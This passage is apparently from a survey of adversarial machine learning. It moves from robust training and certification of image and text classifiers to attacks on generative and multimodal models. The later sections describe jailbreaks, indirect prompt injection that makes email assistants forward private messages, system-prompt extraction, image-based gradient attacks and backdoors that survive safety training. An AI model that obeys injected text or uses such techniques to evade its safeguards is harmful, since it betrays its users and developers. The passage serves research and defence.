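Here *f* gives a probability for every class. The first term rewards correct answers on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and attacked images, and β sets the weight of this penalty. (The paper writes β as 1/λ.) The second term does not use the label, so a designer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

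They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with barely one when going from 1 to 5.

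The paper gives a toy example in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Points lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. A classifier that knows the stripes makes no errors, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an attacker cannot change its answer. The example is weaker than it looks, because a point moved into the next stripe really does have the other label. The first classifier labels the moved point correctly, but this is counted as an error because the answer is compared with the point's original label.

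### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated figures to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss of ordinary PGD.

Suppose a network scores "cat" at 5, "dog" at 3 and "frog" at 1. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no label, but it brings the probability of "cat" so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD has nowhere to go. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the lead of the correct class over its best rival by the gap between the first and third scores:

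−(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5.

The result is the same after the multiplication. It rises above zero only when the label is wrong.

Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them:

- APGD with cross-entropy. It starts with a step of twice the budget, halves the step when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD with a version of the new loss that aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
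- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change.
- The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks in the package fail. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 published models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. The test has become slow to run, and *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports times of about 115 and 177 hours for two leading CIFAR-10 models on a single V100 graphics card.

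RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack but lowers a score when somebody finds a better attack, which affects the order near the top of the list. MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its activations, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that approximates the gradient through the added operation reduces this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that the network scores without MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore ranks the MeanSparse model second, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack score and calls it the most robust. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation layer, drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker prepares examples on the network it was built from.

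### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Two other leaderboard entries, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), help to trace the progress. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues hold first place with *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists them first as of June 2026. But the leaderboard does not include a higher result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues.

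| Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | Real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
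| Wu and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(The TRADES entry used a budget of 0.031.)

Much of the gain came from data. The network in the 2020 paper scores 57.14% without the extra images and 65.87% with them. In adversarial training, robustness on new images often starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) calls synthetic images arguably the most effective remedy so far.

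Wu and colleagues varied the ratio of synthetic to real training images. With no synthetic images, their network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. These rose to 94.4% and 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every real one, so at least part of the loss in clean accuracy attributed to robust training came from a shortage of data. The TRADES weight β also mattered less with this much data. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by two points and left robust accuracy at about 71%.

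Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These averages include many old models, and more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. The leaderboard's first entry is one point less accurate than the ordinary model in the table, but that model was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, nearly six points above the first entry.

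Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that training with a ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Their best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train on a dataset of thumbnail-sized images. They also trained many smaller models to see how robustness grows with model size, data and image quality, and the fitted curves level off at about 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

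They also showed people the attacked images that fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. One attacked horse no longer looked like a horse to them, so the attacker had changed the right answer, as with the stripes. The human study was small and the estimate is an extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, a model with a perfect score on this benchmark would be giving some images labels that no longer fit.

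Training with one attack step instead of ten, from a random start or with added noise, saves computation but can fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests in which a network trained with plain FGSM had 74.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255, the same method gave 80.2% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two modified one-step methods kept 30% and 32% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, so a designer who skips the strong test could deploy such a model without noticing.

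### An attack under another norm

All the robust accuracies in the table are for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who changes every value in a 32×32 image equally can move each by only 2.3/255, but one who changes a single value can move it by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

Huang and colleagues ran AutoAttack under ℓ2 on models trained for ℓ∞. The 2023 model trained with 50 million synthetic images keeps 70.69% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 69.78% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That ℓ2 result is about 15 points below the 84.97% that Wu and colleagues list for a network of the same architecture trained for ℓ2. On ImageNet, one network trained for ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 kept 54.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at that budget and 43.5% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

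So robustness partly carries over, at least between these norms and at these budgets, but it can also vanish. Gilmer and colleagues reduced a leading ℓ∞ defence's accuracy to zero by changing the background of handwritten digits, and Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier lost accuracy sharply at budgets just above the 0.3 used in training.

### Adversarial training for text

The most direct way to train a text model for robustness is data augmentation, which means attacking the training texts and adding the successful adversarial examples to the training set with their original labels. Repeating the attack at every training step, as is done for image models, would be slow. TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking the 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries. Designers usually attack once and reuse the examples, which were made to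 fool an earlier version of the model.

Other methods avoid the search by using gradients to perturb word vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, added a small gradient-based change to the vectors of each text. They first scaled the vectors to a standard size, because the model could otherwise make any fixed perturbation harmless by making its vectors longer. Their "virtual" version uses the perturbation that most changes the model's current prediction, an idea the second term of TRADES also follows. This doesn't require labels, so it also works on unlabelled text. The error rate on unperturbed IMDB reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%.

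*FreeLB* (2019) takes several gradient steps on the word vectors. Each backward pass also yields a gradient for the parameters. FreeLB adds up these gradients, which ordinary PGD training discards, and uses them to update the parameters. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image models. Here it was meant to raise accuracy on ordinary text, and it did. Those scores are not evidence that the models resist word-substitution attacks.

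They might not, because a small change to a word's vector lands between words, as a gradient step does, so the model trains on inputs that no text can produce. A larger perturbation budget can include words with the wrong meaning. In the two-number embedding used earlier, "nice" and "bad" are both 0.41 away from "good", so a circle around "good" wide enough to reach "nice" also includes "bad", and a model trained on it would learn to treat "good" and "bad" alike.

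Training over synonym sets replaces the circle around each word's vector with a list of permitted substitutes, written by the designer. The model trains only on those substitutes or on mixtures of their vectors. For "good" and "nice", the mixtures are the points on the line between the two, which stays away from "bad". Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble trains on random mixtures of this kind. The points between the two words are still not words, but the training also covers the real substitutes.

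In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of training IMDB classifiers. They attacked the classifiers with a genetic search over permitted synonyms. Accuracy under attack was 8% with ordinary training, 35% with data augmentation, and 75% with training on a bound that covers every combination of synonyms. Augmentation did much worse than training on the bound because even a short text has far more altered versions than any training set could hold.

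### Randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies so far could fall if someone finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, gives a figure that cannot, apart from a small, stated chance of error in the sampling. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 norm below

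*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can alter the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat" and 10% get "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because the clouds of noise around two nearby images overlap, which limits how much the votes can change between them. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change separates "cat" from "dog". If the attacker moves the image by 0.32, the share of "cat" can fall from 90% to no lower than 74%. At 0.64 it can fall to 50%, and the guarantee ends. The proof doesn't depend on what is inside the classifier, so smoothing works with large networks when most other proofs don't.

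The defender has to estimate *p*_A by sampling. If the classifier labels all of 100 noisy copies "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident that *p*_A is at least 0.933, which with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.75. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. Smoothing repeats this sampling for every prediction it certifies, whereas the extra computation for adversarial training is done once, during training.

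Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so they used different noise levels for different radii.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. They did this without training any models. They added noise to each image, used an existing diffusion model to remove it in one step, and passed the result to an existing classifier. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but its published robustness was measured by running attacks, while the 71% doesn't depend on any particular attack.

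The changes that a robustness certificate covers depend on the norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.64 divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. That limit is about 3/255 for a 32×32 image and 0.4/255, less than half of one brightness level, for a 224×224 image. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture far exceeds both limits.

### Certificates for word substitutions

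Jia and colleagues train models with interval bound propagation, which passes a range containing all the permitted inputs through the network, rather than a single input.

Suppose an attack can change "good", whose vector is (0.50, 0.80), to "nice", whose vector is (0.10, 0.70). The first number then lies between 0.10 and 0.50, and the second between 0.70 and 0.80. A classifier computes 2 × (second number) − (first number) and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. Its lowest possible score within these ranges is 2 × 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.90, which is above zero, so neither word can change the label. The actual scores are 1.1 for "good" and 1.3 for "nice". The bound is lower than both because it combines the worst number from each word, and neither word has that pair. If the threshold were 1, the proof would fail even though both words score above it.

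In a longer text, each word gets its own box, so a twenty-word text needs twenty boxes however many combinations of synonyms it allows. The designer passes all the boxes through the network layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so Jia and colleagues trained the network to keep the final range on the right side of the boundary. Their best IMDB model had a certified accuracy of about 74% and an accuracy of 75% under the genetic attack. A stronger attack using the same synonym lists could therefore lower its accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

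For images, proven accuracy is also close to accuracy under attack, but clean accuracy is low. RobustBench lists one verifiably robust CIFAR-10 model, a five-layer network with 32.24% proven accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack. The proof is nearly exact, but the network has to be so simple and constrained that its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading adversarially trained models are more than twice as accurate under attack, but have no proof of robustness.

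Interval bounds become too loose to be useful in a deep network such as BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem by applying randomised smoothing to words, replacing each word with a random choice from its synonym list instead of adding noise. An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes which list the defender draws from, but the old and new lists overlap. If every pair of lists shares 95% of its words, changing *k* words can shift each label's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.95^*k*. With 90% of the votes for "positive" and 10% for "negative", the label is safe as long as this shift is below 0.4, which allows up to nine substitutions. If all the synonyms in a group share one list, substitutions cannot change the vote, and the method gives the same protection as synonym encoding.

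Smoothing with synonym lists, like smoothing for images, treats the classifier as a black box and must run it many times on each text. The certificate also depends on the quality of the lists. If a list links "fine" to "thin", the certificate guarantees the same prediction even when that swap changes the meaning. Nor does the certificate cover attacks that use a good synonym missing from the list.

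A text certificate covers only the listed substitutions, and people who post abuse have little reason to limit themselves to those. A model with a valid proof for every word of a news item may still change its label when "mood" becomes "mooP". The proof also does not cover Jia and Liang's added sentences or ROCKET's "peace peace peace". An ℓ2 radius at least includes every change of a given size, not only those that someone thought to list.

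## How the categories change for generative and multimodal models

A certificate for an image or a film review proves that its label will not change. A generative model produces text, images or other content, so it has no fixed list of labels to protect. Several other assumptions behind the classifier scheme also fail for generative models.

### What the classifier scheme took for granted

An attack on a classifier succeeds if *f*(*x* + η) ≠ *y*, which requires a known correct label *y*. Generative tasks often have no single correct answer; a request for a cover letter, for example, has many good ones. If the developer is concerned about harm, an attack succeeds when the answer is harmful, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers at first searched answers for set phrases, and now usually ask another language model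 to judge them. Many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Human judges are also unreliable, since a non-expert cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an image, so that the original label stays correct. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier, because "dog" is then the correct label. But a developer who wants a chatbot never to explain how to build a bomb wants it to refuse whatever the user types, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues called this category unconstrained input, and researchers who attack language models almost always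 allow it. Without a budget, it is hard to compare two attacks, or even to decide what counts as an attack. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and has the model repeat it gets harmful output, but has not exposed a new weakness.

Attackers may also change the model itself. Researchers who study evasion of image classifiers rule this out, because the attacker could retrain the classifier to be wrong. But someone who wants a language model's dangerous knowledge can retrain a downloaded copy without caring which other abilities it loses.

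The classifier scheme also relied on a clear separation between data and instructions. A BERT classifier processes a film review only as data, and nothing in the review can give it a new task. A chatbot receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents it looks up as a single sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

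The boundary of the training data is also less clear, which complicates membership inference. Rando and colleagues note that a language model may have learned much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia without having been trained on the book. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers also struggle to find comparable texts that they know were not in it.

### NIST's generative taxonomy

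In the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as attackers' goals for generative models and add a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. A misused system may work perfectly for the person using it while the harm falls on somebody else.

| Axis | Predictive models | Generative models |
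|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training (pre-training and fine-tuning) or deployment |
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same three, plus misuse |
| Capability | Control of training data, parameters, later inputs or source code; queries; a limit on labels | Control of training data, parameters or resources that the model reads; queries |
| Knowledge | A subsection of its own | One paragraph that refers back to that subsection |

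The list of attacker capabilities for predictive models puts everyone who can alter the inputs at deployment in one category. The list for generative models separates a person who types a prompt (query access) from one who plants text in a web page or document that the model will read (resource control). It also omits the limit on the attacker's control over labels, since most of the training text has no labels.

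Attacker knowledge has no subsection for generative models, but the paragraph at the end of the list of capabilities still uses the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box. The entry on query access also partly covers attacker knowledge, because it distinguishes services by how much they return, such as whether the attacker sees token probabilities. This resembles the difference between score-based and decision-based attacks on classifiers. Knowledge and control also tend to occur together for generative models, because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can both read and change them.

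Most of the generative taxonomy is organised by the attacker's route into the system:

| Route | Attacker | What the attacker controls | Main goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Someone who supplies data or a model | Training data or parameters | Any of the four |
| Direct prompting | The system's main user | Queries | Misuse, privacy, integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Documents, web pages or emails that the model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy |

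Supply-chain attacks matter more for generative models because one organisation often trains a large general model and many others build products on it. The training data may come from a published list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace their content. To guard against this, the list's publisher can provide a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file. Anyone who downloads a file can then check whether it has changed since it was listed, but not whether it was malicious to begin with. An attacker can also publish a poisoned model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning or safety training, although Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

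The taxonomy's index lists "supply chain attacks" next to the goals, although they are a method that can serve different goals. A supplier might poison a model so that it becomes useless, leaks data or ignores its restrictions. Xu and colleagues made a similar mistake when they classified poisoning as a goal.

Direct prompting attacks may come from an optimiser, a person writing prompts by hand, or a second language model that proposes prompts and learns from a judge's verdicts. According to the taxonomy, manual attacks work because a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, and because the safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can process.

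Some of these attacks aim to extract the system prompt rather than forbidden content, and companies may treat that prompt as a trade secret. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the system will read it, such as on a web page, and never has to use the system. The text might harm availability by making a search assistant slow down or stop using one of its functions. It might harm integrity by making the assistant give a false summary or recommend a fraudulent product, or harm privacy by making an email assistant forward private messages. Researchers have also described messages that spread like computer worms by making each recipient's assistant send copies to that person's contacts.

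### The 2023 edition and the 2026 draft

The 2023 edition, which came out in January 2024, has the same broad division into predictive and generative systems but differs in several details:

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth goal | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| Control over the model | Source code | Parameters |
| Goals of indirect prompt injection | All four | Availability, integrity and privacy |
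| Attacker's knowledge of generative models | Mentioned, but with no subsection | A paragraph that refers back to the predictive part |

Vassilev and colleagues originally defined abuse as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives, such as promoting hate speech or writing malicious code. Using a model to write propaganda when it has no restriction against this is abuse under the older definition, but it is not misuse enablement under the newer one, because the user has not bypassed any restriction. The newer definition avoids the need to decide which uses are harmful, but the same request can be an attack on one company's model and ordinary use of another's.

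The change from source code to parameters also narrowed the section on supply chains. The older version included a common software flaw, in which opening a downloaded model file can run hidden code. The newer version covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leaves other flaws to ordinary computer security. NIST says it restructured the generative section to reflect recent developments and how businesses use the technology.

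NIST (2026) released a further draft on 9 November that concentrates on agents. An agent is a system that repeatedly prompts a model, uses tools such as a web browser to carry out the actions the model selects, and feeds the results back to the model. The draft has a separate index for attacks on agents and refers to "super intelligence" systems where earlier editions referred to AI. It is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

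### Who attacks whom

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. A jailbreak is a prompting attack meant to get past restrictions on a model's output. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that they override those of its developer or user. The typical cases differ in who attacks whom:

| | Typical jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
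| Attacker | The user | A third party |
| Target | The developer's restrictions | The user, through the user's own assistant |
| Success | The model produces restricted output | The model does what the third party wants |
| Must the request be harmful in itself? | Usually | No |

The last row matters in practice because the defender has to know who wrote an instruction and whether that person has the authority to give it. An instruction to forward an invoice is legitimate if the user types it, but an attack if it comes from an email that the assistant is summarising. A filter that looks for harmful content can't detect the attack, because the instruction contains no harmful content in either case.

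Success is also easier to measure for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues observe that the goal is often a specific action, such as sending an email, so a tester can check whether it happened. But the test needs a realistic set of tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap because the first describes an aim and the second a method. A user who overrides a company's system prompt to reach its database is attacking the company by injecting instructions directly. A planted document can also contain a jailbreak, and Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection. A benchmark for "prompt injection" may therefore test attacks by users, attacks planted in web pages, or both.

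### Sorting multimodal attacks by objective

A multimodal language model takes in images, audio or video as well as text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort attacks on such models by the attacker's main objective. They describe 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities in detail:

| Family | Works | What goes wrong | Example |
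|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 20 | The model gives a wrong answer | Altered images made Google's Bard chatbot misdescribe them |
| Safety and jailbreak | 21 | The model produces prohibited output | A single altered image weakened safeguards for many requests |
| Control and injection | 14 | The model follows the attacker instead of the user | An altered image made an assistant use tools that nobody had asked for |
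| Poisoning and backdoors | 11 | Training plants a lasting fault | A small number of poisoned image-text pairs changed a model's behaviour |

The counts add up to 66 because one work, which uses a backdoor to achieve a jailbreak, appears in two families.

The examples show why Jain and colleagues reject sorting by modality, the type of input. The first three rows all involve altered images, but the failures are a wrong description, a broken safeguard and an unauthorised action. A survey sorted by modality would group these three together and separate image jailbreaks from speech jailbreaks, although both involve the same failure of safety training. Many attacks also use several modalities at once and would have to appear under each. Jain and colleagues also object to sorting by task, because the same attack can appear in different applications.

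Jain and colleagues define three of their attack families (integrity, safety and control) by what goes wrong, but define poisoning by when the attacker acts. Although their rule is to give each attack one main family, they count some work twice, under both poisoning and one of the other three. They also have no family for privacy or availability, which NIST treats as separate goals. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a user's files, they classify the attack under control, whereas NIST classifies it as a privacy compromise.

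Jain and colleagues still record the modalities. Of the 65 works, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study and do not show that vision is the weakest input. Jain and colleagues treat the attacker's knowledge as a separate axis, on which 36 works are black-box, 16 white-box, four gray-box and nine mixed.

### How images bring gradients back

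Attackers on text models have had trouble using gradients because words do not come in small increments. According to Rando and colleagues, optimising prompts for large language models token by token is so inefficient that it comes close to random search, and people working by hand still find better attacks. An image input removes this obstacle, because the model processes it in steps that an attacker can differentiate:

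1. An encoder turns the picture *x* into vectors.
2. A fusion step combines these with the vectors for the user's words.
3. The language model uses the combination to give every possible next token a probability, and builds its answer one token at a time.

Suppose an attacker with full access wants the model to describe a photograph of a cat as "a small dog". If the tokens of that description are *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the loss adds up how unlikely the model finds each one:

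*L* = −Σ log *p*(*tₖ* | *x* + η, question, *t*₁ … *tₖ*₋₁).

Back-propagation gives the gradient of this loss for every pixel. The attacker can then use projected gradient descent to lower the loss while keeping the perturbation η within a budget, ‖η‖ ≤ ε, as in an attack on an image classifier. Small steps work for images because changing a pixel value by 1/255 still gives a valid picture, whereas a small step from a word's vector lands between words.

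The attacker may not need access to the language model. Developers often build on image encoders that someone else trained, and their models inherit the encoders' weaknesses. In the 2023 Bard example, the researchers prepared the images on other encoders and used them in a transfer attack. Jain and colleagues report that the images also fooled other commercial chatbots.

Jain and colleagues include a norm budget in all their formulas, including the one for jailbreaks, but a budget makes sense only for some of these attackers. In an integrity attack, the picture has to remain recognisable as a cat, because otherwise "a small dog" might be a fair description. A third party who sends a picture to someone else's assistant may need to hide the change from the recipient. A user who jailbreaks a model supplies the picture and is the only person who sees it, so has no need to keep the change small.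 Robustness at 8/255 would therefore be weak evidence of safety against such a user.

Vassilev and colleagues report emerging evidence that an attack on one modality can compromise a whole multimodal model unless the developer trains it to use the overlap between modalities. Accurate text, for example, may not correct a misleading picture. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several modalities at once. An attacker can alter seven combinations of inputs (2³ − 1) in a model with three modalities and 31 in a model with five, so adversarial training on every combination may take too much computation.

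### Sorting by target and by tool

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys attacks that involve diffusion models and sorts them by modality. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean images, but an attacker can also use one to produce adversarial inputs. Of the fifty papers in the survey, eighteen cover attacks on image classifiers, ten cover attacks on models that combine vision and language, and four cover attacks on text or language models. Another four cover attacks on language models that themselves work by diffusion, four cover defences, and ten cover attacks that don't use diffusion, included for comparison.

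They then classify what the diffusion model does:

| Role | Use in the attack |
|---|---|
| Trained generator | The attacker trains it to produce adversarial inputs |
| Frozen, with latent perturbation | The attacker alters its internal code for an input and has it rebuild the input |
| Frozen, with guidance | A score steers the removal of noise towards an adversarial result |
| Off-the-shelf | The attacker runs an existing model as it is |
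| Renderer | It only draws pictures for a larger attack |
| Victim | It is the model under attack |

Another axis covers the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and how accessible the target is. The roles separate attackers who use a diffusion model's gradients from those who need only the images it generates, a distinction that Jain and colleagues' objectives do not capture.

Sorting by modality works here because Alotaibi and Ahmed want to know which techniques researchers have tried on images but not yet on text. The difference between eighteen papers and four shows this gap directly, and sorting by objective would hide it. Sorting by objective is more useful to a developer deciding which failures to prevent. An image made with a diffusion model to jailbreak a chatbot correctly belongs under "safety" in one survey and "vision-language" in the other.

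### Filters, rewriting, safety training and permissions

Most defences for generative models have a counterpart among those for classifiers:

| For classifiers | For generative models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Filters on prompts and answers | The filter has to judge meaning |
| Input transformation | Paraphrasing, splitting text into different tokens, or combining answers to several altered prompts | Rewriting may change the request |
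| Adversarial training | Safety training, including training on known attacks | No budget defines the worst case |
| Certified defence | No close counterpart | A proof needs a stated limit on the attacker |
| No close counterpart | Limits on an agent's permissions | The designer assumes that some attacks will succeed |

Fu and Zhang's grouping of defences by when they act still fits, because safety training changes a model's parameters, while filters and rewriting usually do not.

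A detector for a classifier mostly has to find signs of tampering in the input. A filter for a chatbot can also check the answer, which may be plainly harmful even if the prompt looked innocent. But the filter is often a language model too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. They also cite a proof that such filters cannot stop every impermissible output. For example, dangerous knowledge can be spread over several answers that are each harmless alone. False alarms also remain a problem, because most chatbot users are not attackers.

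One form of rewriting is based on randomised smoothing. In SmoothLLM, the defender makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and combines the answers. Votes are easy to count when every answer is "cat" or "dog", but answers to an open question rarely match word for word, so the defender has to count something simpler, such as whether the model refused. The extra runs cost money, and the altered prompts may lower the quality of the answer.

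Other defenders mark which parts of the input come from outside, for example by enclosing them in tags. This method has no equivalent among image transformations, because every pixel a classifier receives is data. Marking addresses the main difficulty in prompt injection, which is separating instructions from outside text, but it works only if the model uses the marks. Some developers therefore train models to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text from third parties.

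Safety training uses example answers and human ratings to steer a model away from harmful output. It resembles adversarial training when the examples include attacks. Mądry and colleagues could search for the worst perturbation within a budget at every step, whereas developers of language models mostly train on attacks that are already known. Some instead perturb the model's internal vectors, as Miyato and colleagues did with word vectors, which avoids searching for words. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. By that result, if training makes the behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still trigger it.

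Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection also have to withstand adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that such attacks got past most of the recent defences they tested.

Limiting a model's permissions can reduce the harm from an attack even if the model does not resist it. A classifier only returns a label, but an agent may be able to send messages, spend money or delete files. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model will behave maliciously once it has read untrusted text. An email assistant might use one model to read incoming mail and another, which never sees that mail, to send messages. An injected instruction could still spoil a summary, but it could not make the assistant forward the inbox. This separation makes the assistant less useful, because many tasks require reading untrusted text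 and then acting on it.

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a successful jailbreak reveals less. They may leave harmful material out of the training data, or try to make the finished model "unlearn" it. Leaving it out can make the model worse at recognising harmful content, and attackers have recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Removing knowledge helps more against jailbreaks in which the answer itself is the harm than against prompt injection, while limiting a model's permissions helps more against prompt injection.

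### Measuring progress without a budget

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may fail to produce meaningful progress. Their paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and the 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The newer title overstates their argument. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but say that robustness to the worst attacks has barely improved.

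They compare six research areas against seven difficulties, such as defining success, searching for attacks and reproducing results. Poisoning has all seven. Jailbreaks, prompt injection and unlearning have six each, models meant to resist fine-tuning have five, and membership inference has three. Some of these difficulties come from how companies operate rather than from the research problems themselves. For example, many leading models are available only as services that their owners update without notice, so a researcher who repeats an attack a month later may be testing a different system. Poisoning experiments are also expensive, because a proper one trains one model with the poison and one without, and a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

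One objection the paper also discusses is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the input, whereas a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to check that a model will never reveal it. They also consider the objection that layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough without any guarantee. They agree that such systems protect users, but argue that complexity and secrecy keep researchers from testing them properly.

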